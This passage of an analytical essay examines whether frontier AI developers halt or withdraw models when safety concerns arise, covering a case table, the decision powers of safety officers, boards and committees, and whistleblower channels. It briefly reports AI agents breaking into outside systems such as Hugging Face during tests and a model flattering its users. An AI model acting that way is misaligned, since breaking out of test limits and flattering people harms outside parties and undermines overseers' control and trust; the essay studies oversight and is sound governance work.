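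There is even less evidence about Chinese developers. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea from February to April 2025, but it did so to comply with the country's privacy regulator, which had objected to its handling of personal data. No Chinese developer is widely reported to have held back a model because it was too dangerous, even though Chinese models now have dangerous capabilities. Constantin notes that Anthropic judged in October 2026 that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. GLM-5.3's developer may have weighed the same risk and decided differently, or may never have tested for it.

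### The cases side by side

| Case | Source of the warning | Who decided | Action and duration | Cost | Who judged it safe to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Galactica (2022) | Outside scientists | Meta | Demo withdrawn after about three days | A free demo | Demo did not return |
| Google, Bard (2023) | Staff and risk reviewers | Senior leaders | Launched anyway | None | No halt |
| Google, Gemini images (2024) | Users | Google | Pictures of people off for about six months | One feature | Google |
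| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Safety staff | Amodei | Nearly a week of extra tests | Slightly late launch | Anthropic's team |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o (2025) | Testers, then users | OpenAI, no person named | Launched, then rolled back within days | One update | OpenAI |
| xAI, Grok (July 2025) | Users | xAI | Text replies on X stopped temporarily | Small; next model launched on time | xAI |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview (2026) | Internal tests | Anthropic | Partners only from April until June | Part of its lead, by Amodei's account | Anthropic |
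| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | US government | US government | Withdrawn worldwide for over two weeks | Sales of its best models | US government |
| Anthropic, break-ins during tests (July 2026) | OpenAI's disclosure, then a review of logs; UK testers | Anthropic | Some tests and training paused, in part for several weeks | Part of its training | Anthropic |
| Google, Gemini break-ins (May 2026) | Not public | Not public | No halt on record | None known | No halt on record |
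| Meta, Muse break-in (2026) | Not public | Not public | No halt on record | None known | No halt on record |
| Anthropic, next model (November 2026) | No incident | Anthropic | Pretraining delayed at least six weeks | Disputed | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, new releases (November 2026) | Internal check of misuse filters | Anthropic | General release paused until the filters improve | Later launches | Anthropic |

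The halts prompted by a company's own findings all involved models that were still in training, under test or not yet on general sale. The withdrawals of live products all followed outside complaints or a government order. What companies withdrew by choice was a demo, a single feature or a recent update that could be reversed by restoring an older version. No developer in the table took a profitable leading model off the market because of something only its staff knew.

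That gap matters because withdrawing a model is harder for a company than delaying one. A delayed model has no users yet, and the developer can hope to recover the sales later. Withdrawing a model disrupts existing customers and leads people to ask why the company sold it. Cases of delay are therefore weaker evidence about withdrawal than they seem. If a safety case failed six months after release, the closest precedents would be GPT-4o and Grok, where the public had already seen the fault.

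Halts under public pressure are also weak evidence of what a developer would do in the situations that a safety case is mainly about. Users could see that GPT-4o was flattering them, but they could not see that a model was close to being able to help with a biological weapon, or that a monitor had stopped working. A company that responds only to embarrassment would do nothing in those cases. The warnings about Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos are stronger evidence, because in each case company insiders could have stayed quiet and the public would probably not have found out for some time.

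Most of this favourable evidence comes from Anthropic, partly because it publishes a lot. Its record is still mixed. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced into a decision.

### The cases nobody hears about

At the end of July 2026, two voluntary delays at Anthropic were publicly known, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview. A blog post a month later also disclosed the training rollback in February, the freeze in April and the pauses that summer. The rollback had gone undisclosed for six months. Other developers may well discard a few days of bad training fairly often without mentioning it, so a company with no recorded halts may still have halted.

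Ignored warnings become public in other ways. The warnings about Bard were leaked. OpenAI described its testers' doubts about GPT-4o after it had already withdrawn the update, and Google confirmed the Gemini break-ins when a newspaper asked. In a post about incidents it had already disclosed, Anthropic admitted that its reviewers had dismissed valid warnings. In each case, something else had drawn attention first. If managers overruled a warning and no visible harm followed, the warning would probably stay hidden, and most overruled warnings may be of this kind.

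So both halts and ignored warnings are missing from the record, and neither Laplace's rule nor any other formula can correct for that by adding up the known cases. The two omissions are unlikely to cancel out, because companies have more reason to publicise their halts than the warnings they ignored. Anthropic described its earlier halts while its own employees were calling for a slower pace. A fair count would need a log, kept at the time, of every serious warning and the name of the person who decided how to respond.

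## Who can say no: the recorded powers of safety staff and boards

Readers would learn little from a name in such a log unless they also knew that person's powers. Google's risk reviewers could object to the launch of Bard, but a manager overruled them. Anthropic's safety team got extra time to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the chief executive agreed, and he could have refused. Companies often describe decision rights, the recognised powers to approve, block or reverse a decision, so loosely that outsiders can't tell an adviser from someone who can stop a release.

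### Advice, sign-off and veto

An adviser gives an opinion that the decision-maker may ignore. If a rule requires someone's sign-off, work waits until that person approves it. If someone has a veto, work goes ahead unless they step in. An attentive holder of either power can block a model. But if the holder says nothing because they are overworked or unaware of the problem, only the sign-off rule stops the model.

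Suppose a company builds ten seriously flawed models over several years. Its safety officer has time to examine six of them and finds the flaw in five. With a veto, the officer stops those five. With a sign-off rule, the four unexamined models also have to wait, so only one flawed model is released. But the rule also delays sound models, and eventually a manager will press the officer to approve something unread. If the officer approves all four unexamined models, five flawed models are released, the same number as with a veto.

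OpenAI's cybersecurity tests ran on the permissive default in 2026, meaning that a test continued unless someone had a reason to stop it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who monitor OpenAI's corporate restructuring, reports that on 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious agent activity to one of these tests but advised that stopping it "was not required", and that agents broke into Hugging Face the following month.

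In September, OpenAI proposed reversing this default for part of its work. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company wrote that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would include runs already under way. But OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal, and it was still writing the framework that would make the practice a rule.

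A sign-off right also depends on the job security of the person who holds it. If the chief executive can replace a safety officer who refuses to sign off, the refusal is effectively only advice, although ignoring it would be embarrassing.

### Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft each Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. Anthropic then shares their decision with its board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors.

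The board and the Trust must approve a report only if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because competitors' models already pose the same danger. An extra check makes sense, since in a careless industry a company could use that argument to justify almost anything. But the policy does not define what counts as a major role, and the chief executive and the officer see the report first. They could probably avoid the vote by basing the case on Anthropic's own safeguards. The board and the Trust could still object when they received the report, though the model might be in use by then.

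This procedure does not cover each new model, because Risk Reports come out only periodically. For individual models, the policy makes the officer responsible for approving relevant development and deployment decisions. That appears to make the officer's sign-off mandatory, but the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and it does not identify who can appoint or dismiss the officer. It is therefore unclear whether the officer can block a release or only advise against it.

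The officer also interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it. The person who applies a rule can therefore also argue that it doesn't apply or should change. The board must approve any change, after consulting the Trust.

The first two people to hold the post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, are both co-founders of Anthropic. A co-founder is harder to push aside than a hired compliance officer and can more easily refuse. But co-founders also have a lot of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each with more than 242 million shares, including some options. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having any financial interest in the company, so neither man could serve as one. The founders' pledge to give 80% of their equity to charity reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

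### Advisers at OpenAI and councils at Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less formal power than Anthropic's officer. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews test results and safeguards and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leaders may also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". They appoint its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, so they could replace a member they found troublesome when the term ended.

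Under the framework, the group should also make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. This is reasonable for most problems, but it discourages the group from recommending a halt.

One argument for keeping the group advisory is that one accountable person has to weigh everything. Another is that a committee able to stall a release could also stall an urgent shutdown. OpenAI could address the second by letting its leaders halt work without the group while requiring the group's consent to restart, but its framework does not separate the two decisions. OpenAI does promise to keep a record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations, which would make the group's advice harder for a chief executive to ignore.

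The group's role may also be hard to enforce. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties, mostly covers models already available to customers. Not For Private Gain points out that the document omits the group's responsibility for judging dangerous capabilities and safeguards. If so, a chief executive who bypassed the group might break OpenAI's voluntary framework without breaking the one that California can enforce. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the voluntary framework. The staged safety reviews that OpenAI described in November are a more cautious default, but they don't have to involve the advisory group.

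Google DeepMind requires a governance body to approve the safety case before general release. This rule looks stronger on paper, but it is less clear who would refuse approval. The February 2025 version of the company's framework named several bodies that might approve the response to a worrying test result, including an AGI Safety Council led by the co-founder Shane Legg and a broader council at Google. Google publishes no votes from any of them. It is therefore unsurprising that the Future of Life Institute had difficulty working out who could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

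When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never publicly named the members. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended years of talks in which DeepMind sought a more independent legal structure. No one outside Google's chain of command is publicly known to have the right to stop a Gemini model.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

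OpenAI's board committee gained power while companies were weakening their written promises to pause. OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May of that year, with chief executive Sam Altman as one of its four members. At that point it could only make recommendations to the full board. In September, OpenAI reorganised the committee without Altman, and Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The Decoder reported that the committee, together with the full board, could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

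The committee's present powers date from October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit. The directors of such a corporation must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). One concession requires the company's directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions about safety and security.

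Under another concession, the committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", according to the terms in Delaware News (2025). It can do so even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release, so it doesn't have to show that the company broke a rule. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee's remit covers existential risks but also "the entire swath of safety and security issues". The article's examples include chatbots that harm people's mental health.

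The committee's powers before a release are less clear. The Delaware terms let it oversee development and require safety measures, but releases are the only thing they explicitly let it halt. A power to block releases would not have stopped the July 2026 break-in, which happened during internal testing. The terms also don't specify whether the committee can withdraw a model already on sale.

Outsiders also don't know what happens if the committee does nothing. The Delaware terms describe something like a veto, under which a release might go ahead unless the committee stopped it. *Not For Private Gain* refers to a contractual right of approval, under which a release might have to wait for the committee. OpenAI has not published the contract.

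Kolter testified on 12 May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. He said its requests for information had also delayed models before final review on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. This is the best public evidence that anyone outside a leading AI developer's management has delayed its models. Kolter was under oath and colleagues could have contradicted his account of internal events, so lying would have been risky.

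The public doesn't know which models Kolter meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. Management may have accepted the delays because it respects the committee or because they did the company little harm. His testimony predates the break-in and the Astra decisions. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the break-in, but has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

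Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the independence and staff to find things out for itself. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreements required a second such director by late October, and OpenAI had not yet named one. It had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The committee's members work part-time, and there was no public sign that they had any dedicated staff. The campaign opposed the restructuring, and this affects how it interprets the evidence, but OpenAI could easily answer the complaint about staffing by disclosing how many people work for the committee.

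Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been describing oversight. If he was, his description fits poorly with an agreement that gives a nonprofit committee the power to halt releases.

### Anthropic's Trust and the stock listing

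Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power over the board's membership than over the company's decisions. It holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The share generally carries no vote on other shareholder matters, and the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. To stop a release that the chief executive wanted, the trustees would usually have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them and hope the new ones acted in time. This is a slow way to stop a single release, though it could work against a leader who was reckless for months.

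Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust can also stop company decisions, and calls the Trust opaque. One such power is approving Risk Reports that rely on competitors' behaviour. Anthropic says that in April 2026 it also gave the Trust the right to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and made regular briefings a written requirement. These additions don't by themselves let the Trust halt anything, but they may give trustees the information they need to act on a problem.

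In October, four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board belonged to the Trust, but one of the four was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The Trust had therefore elected only half of the six sitting directors. The others were a director elected by investors and Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and the president. The chief executive breaks ties, so if the directors had split along those lines over whether to overrule Dario Amodei, he would have cast the deciding vote. The trustees could have prevented this by filling their empty seat.

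The rules for changing the Trust are only partly public. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. As loops points out, the company's certificate of incorporation contains no such override, and converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock requires the Trust's agreement. Any override must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published, so outsiders cannot check how many votes an override takes or whose votes count.

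The November 2026 listing gave the founders more control over the rest of the company. The seven co-founders control a new entity, Founder LLC, whose one share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including electing the directors the Trust does not choose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven decides how to vote that share. While all seven remain, any four can outvote all other shareholders combined on these matters. If a vote to override the Trust counts the founders' share, outside investors cannot reach a supermajority without the founders.

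Anthropic's prospectus warns that the company may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission. Its status as a public benefit corporation makes such a choice, including a decision to halt, easier to defend in court against angry investors. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), the company expects to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

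The 50.1% voting majority is weak evidence that these founders would halt, because founders who never meant to halt would also want protection from their shareholders. It also prevents shareholders who think the company is reckless from outvoting its leaders. The Trust's board seats are better evidence, because the founders gave up some control to create them.

According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on the October filing, the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules. This exempts it from having an independent nominating committee, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both hold seats that the Trust fills. Reuters does not mention this committee having a power to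 halt releases like that of OpenAI's committee.

There is no public record of the Trust or Anthropic's board blocking or delaying a model. Their most obvious chance to resist came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its promise to pause. The board had to approve that change, but the policy required Anthropic only to consult the Trust. The trustees may have agreed with the change or objected unsuccessfully.

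| Who | Power | If they do nothing | Main limit | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Sign-off alongside the chief executive | Work should wait | No rule for disagreements | No public refusal |
| Anthropic's board and Trust | Approval of Risk Reports that lean on competitors' risk | Report should wait | Executives frame the argument | None known |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advice | Leaders can proceed | Leaders appoint its members | Recommendations mostly unpublished |
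| Google DeepMind's governance bodies | Approval of a safety case before general release | Release should wait | Unclear which body decides | None known |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Power to halt a release | Unclear, as the contract is unpublished | Part-time members, no known staff | Two formal requests for delay |

### A safety board that nobody asked

A required sign-off has already failed at OpenAI. In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without waiting for the board. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that Bing had run a small test with an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand,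 although the board approved it later.

The board could refuse only if someone submitted the model to it, and the people running the test could go ahead without its cooperation. A technical lock that kept the model from running for customers until the board recorded its approval would have been harder to bypass. The board's later approval did little to repair the damage, because it taught staff that they could launch first and ask afterwards.

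OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that an employee mentioned it to one of them after a long board meeting at which Altman, the chief executive, had not brought it up. She also reported that Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three new GPT-4 features. Helen Toner, then a part-time director, was able to check this claim against the written record. She asked for the documents and found an approval for only one of the features.

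Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified about the Deployment Safety Board at the 2026 trial. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said that the model in question had not posed a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. This seems right, because a procedure is easy to follow in a low-risk test, and skipping it then is a bad sign for harder cases.

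Other witnesses made broader complaints. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports that two former directors, one of them Toner, also described raising concerns about safety processes. Piedmont Exedra reports that a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, an expert on nonprofit governance, and Campbell each suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. Campbell was a witness for Musk, who owns a competitor, xAI. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. The testimony is good evidence that OpenAI broke its own procedures, but it does little to show that OpenAI is worse than other developers.

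### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned five days later, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

Later testimony shows that the directors had been worried for some time. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four, said he had been concerned for about a year. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct for the independent directors, largely from material Murati supplied. The board did not show the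 memo to the staff, who were deciding that week whether to resign, so most of them never saw the evidence.

This episode shows that a board's legal right to dismiss a chief executive gives it little power if the staff and the main investor can leave and take the business with them, though people often cite it as proof of the broader claim that a board cannot stop an AI company. Toner reportedly told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, so at least one director was prepared to accept severe damage to it, but Altman still returned.

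But a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the directors dismissed the chief executive because trust had broken down, not because they were worried about product safety. Delaying one release for a month is far less threatening than removing a popular leader, and employees who would revolt over the leader might well accept the delay. Kolter's two requests met no resistance, which suggests that employees sometimes do accept delays. The 2023 episode is better evidence of what would happen if a chief executive refused such a request and the board had to enforce it. Anthropic's Trust might face the same difficulty, since its main power is also to change personnel.

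### The promise of computing power

Leaders can also weaken a safety team by keeping it short of resources. In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the next four years. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never received close to that amount and that leaders repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after both of the team's leaders resigned.

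The promise also applied only to a fixed amount of computing power, so if OpenAI's total later grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2% even if OpenAI kept its word. It was unclear whether the 20% meant a fifth of the machines in each of the four years or a fifth of one year's use spread over all four. OpenAI published no accounts showing how much the team received.

At the 2026 trial, Kolter said that other teams were doing some of Superalignment's former research and that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026). The headcount does not show whether OpenAI kept its promise, because researchers also need computing time to run large experiments.

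The episode is relevant to halts because safety staff need computing power to find out whether a safety case has failed. If leaders turn down their requests, staff may never run the test that would produce a warning, and leaders would then have no warning to overrule.

### Records that would count as evidence

A developer that wanted to prove its safety staff had real power could open its decision log to a trusted outsider. The useful entries are those where the staff recommended something the company had reason to resist. Suppose that in one year the staff recommended proceeding 20 times and delaying twice, and the chief executive rejected only the two delays. The company could truthfully report that it followed 91% of its safety advice, even though it never followed advice to delay.

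The log of safety staff's recommendations should show each one as staff first wrote it, the decision, who made it, and the reasons for any overruling. A few overrulings with good reasons would make the log more believable, because constant agreement may mean that staff recommend only what they expect leaders to accept.

Anthropic's policy requires the company to send internal criticism of a Risk Report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust along with the decision, and to give the full report to at least 200 employees. The policy also requires an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures. These requirements are a good start, but the review does not cover whether the decisions themselves were sound.

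Board minutes would show when directors learned of a problem. For the Hugging Face break-in, it matters whether OpenAI's committee heard about the agents' behaviour in June, when it could still have asked the company to stop the tests, or only after the attack. The 2025 agreements require an annual public report on OpenAI's progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose in that report how the company keeps the committee informed and when the committee has delayed a model. Companies keep minutes anyway, so showing the relevant pages to an auditor would take little extra work.

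The last thing to check is who can dismiss the head of safety or cut the team's budget. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, recommends that the board approve any dismissal of a bank's chief risk officer, who has a similar job, and that the bank disclose the dismissal publicly. An AI company could adopt the same rule and give its safety team a fixed budget for computing power. Doing so would also be evidence that its leaders intend to listen to safety staff, because leaders who planned to ignore them would not want to make them so hard to remove.

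### What an unused veto shows

When nobody has ever used a veto, its defenders can say that it works by deterrence, since staff fix problems before they reach the person who could say no, while critics can say that it is powerless. Both explanations are consistent with a record of no vetoes, but they don't make that record equally likely.

An unused veto is stronger evidence that an overseer is powerless at a company that has had several serious warnings than at one that has had none, where it is little evidence at all. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that an effective overseer does not need a formal veto for 70% of serious warnings, because others have already dealt with the problem, and that a powerless overseer fails to use one for 95% of them. One warning without a veto then has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, which is weak evidence of powerlessness. After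 five such warnings, if they are independent, the ratio is about 0.22, and an observer who started at even odds would give the overseer only an 18% chance of being effective.

Deterrence should also produce evidence, such as plans that staff withdrew or changed before a review and releases that slipped while they answered questions. Kolter described delays of that kind, which makes it more likely that his committee has real influence. A powerless overseer would more often hear about problems late, lack the staff to investigate them, or be asked for approval after the event, as the Deployment Safety Board was in the Indian test.

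There is hardly any public evidence of either sort for Anthropic's Trust. The Trust has appointed directors and gained rights to information and outside review, but nobody has described a plan that Anthropic changed because the trustees might object. Such cases may exist, and Anthropic could strengthen its safety case considerably by letting an outsider confirm one.

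## What insiders can reveal: whistleblower channels, surveys and resignations

OpenAI's directors learned of the unapproved GPT-4 test in India because an employee happened to mention it to one of them. Much of what outsiders know about how AI companies handle warnings also comes from employees, through testimony, leaks and resignation notes. A formal reporting channel should make disclosure depend less on luck, because it gives employees another way to reach someone who can act if a manager ignores their warning.

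Suppose an engineer's test shows that a model has a dangerous capability, contrary to the prediction in its safety case. Her manager calls the result a fluke, and the release stays on schedule. She can report this inside the company, go to a regulator or tell the public, but none of these routes guarantees that anyone will act on her warning.

### Reporting inside the company

Anthropic's formal channel covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. When AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, reviewed the channel, other misconduct fell under policies that Anthropic had not published. The channel's scope was more useful when the policy still contained a promise to pause. Anthropic could now release a model despite a bad test result without breaching the policy, as long as it followed its own procedures. An engineer who ran the test might have no breach to report,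 although she could complain if Anthropic misdescribed the test in a Risk Report. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised reporting procedure that lets staff inquire informally about possible breaches, which should help people who aren't sure whether they have seen one.

The channel is well designed for the reports it covers. Staff can report anonymously, and Anthropic promises them a choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the choices must include a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company found unsubstantiated, so a manager can't keep a report from the directors by dismissing it. But a model can go from first warning to public release in much less than three months, and the board hears sooner only if the company has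 substantiated the report and found a material safety risk.

At least 200 Anthropic employees get the company's full Risk Reports, and everyone else with regular clearance gets a lightly redacted version. This access may help as much as the whistleblower channel, because an engineer can't object that a report omits her test if she never sees the report.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is broader. It lets employees, contractors and interns report any good-faith concern that a product might cause harm, including a failure to follow the Preparedness Framework. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive policy at any frontier developer.

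OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally than misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It sets no such targets for safety concerns, and its review of them is "not considered a formal investigation". The compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If so, it can leave the decision with them. Otherwise it may take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

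In the engineer's case, this review would probably catch a manager who had hidden the result. It might not help if the executives knew about the result and chose to release the model anyway, because the right people would then have made an informed decision. If she had evidence of an intentional violation of OpenAI's safety policies, she might do better to report that, because the company treats such violations as misconduct.

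Other developers reveal less. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a whistleblowing policy but had not published it, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer.

### Going to a regulator

California's SB 53 protects employees who take a warning to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer probably qualifies, but a colleague on another team who heard about the result might not. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" here means more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection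 Right On Its First Try*). One surprising test result may not show a risk on that scale.

The law requires more communication with people who report concerns than OpenAI's written policy does. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these employees, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. In its written policy, OpenAI promises people who report anonymously only a follow-up and a notice when the review ends, though it may do more in practice.

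The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously. EU whistleblower protection was due to extend to these reports on 2 August 2026. An engineer in San Francisco could use the tool, but European law would probably do little to protect her if her Californian employer dismissed her.

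No federal law protects AI employees specifically. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect current and former employees and contractors who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the company had broken no law. Sayidali and colleagues, who support the bill, give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that person.

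In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A House package would replace state frontier safety laws, including California's, with federal rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the package had not reached a floor vote by mid-September. Its June draft included whistleblower protections, so the effect on employees would depend on the final text.

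| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Main weakness | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's noncompliance reporting | Staff | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | The policy no longer requires a pause | In use |
| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | Staff, contractors and interns | Misconduct and safety concerns | No time targets for safety concerns | In use |
| SB 53 | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or breaches of the law | Few employees qualify | In force, but Congress may override it |
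| EU AI Office tool | People with a professional link to a developer | Breaches of the AI Act | Little protection outside Europe | Open |
| Federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Security flaws, violations and substantial dangers | No rewards | Not law as of 5 November |

### Going public

The engineer takes the greatest legal risk if she goes to the press. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists, and OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct. European rules sometimes protect public disclosure, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

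Contracts used to make it even harder for staff to speak out. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, the OpenAI researcher who later described the Indian test, left the company and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. Sayidali and colleagues write that he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, and that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That July, whistleblowers complained about other OpenAI agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports their claims that staff could face penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators and had to give up their right to whistleblower rewards.

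A company can have a hotline and still silence people. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline", among other things. The signatories could have known about the hotline and still doubted that it was safe to use or that anyone would act on a report.

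Anthropic now promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. This lets an engineer criticise the company, but she may still have a duty to keep a test result confidential, and her criticism would be much less convincing without that result.

Even without such a contract, she has money at stake. If she leaves, she normally loses her unvested shares, and if her warning delays a major product, the shares she keeps may fall in value. The federal bill would give an employee who suffered retaliation their job back and double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026), but double back pay alone could be small compared with her equity.

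Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, an accusation she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees may become more cautious about raising concerns.

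### Evidence from other industries

Employees do expose serious wrongdoing that official overseers miss. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for about 17% of detections, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC.

Among employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82% said that they had been dismissed, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Money seems to make people more willing to take this risk. In healthcare, where a whistleblower who exposes fraud against the government can often claim part of what it recovers, employees detected 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways too, but the gap seems too large for those differences to explain all of it.

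The federal AI bill offers whistleblowers no reward. The SEC pays them in some cases, so an AI employee might qualify if the company had misled investors about safety. This option has become more relevant to Anthropic since it sold shares to the public. It would not help an employee whose company told investors the truth about a model's safety and released it anyway.

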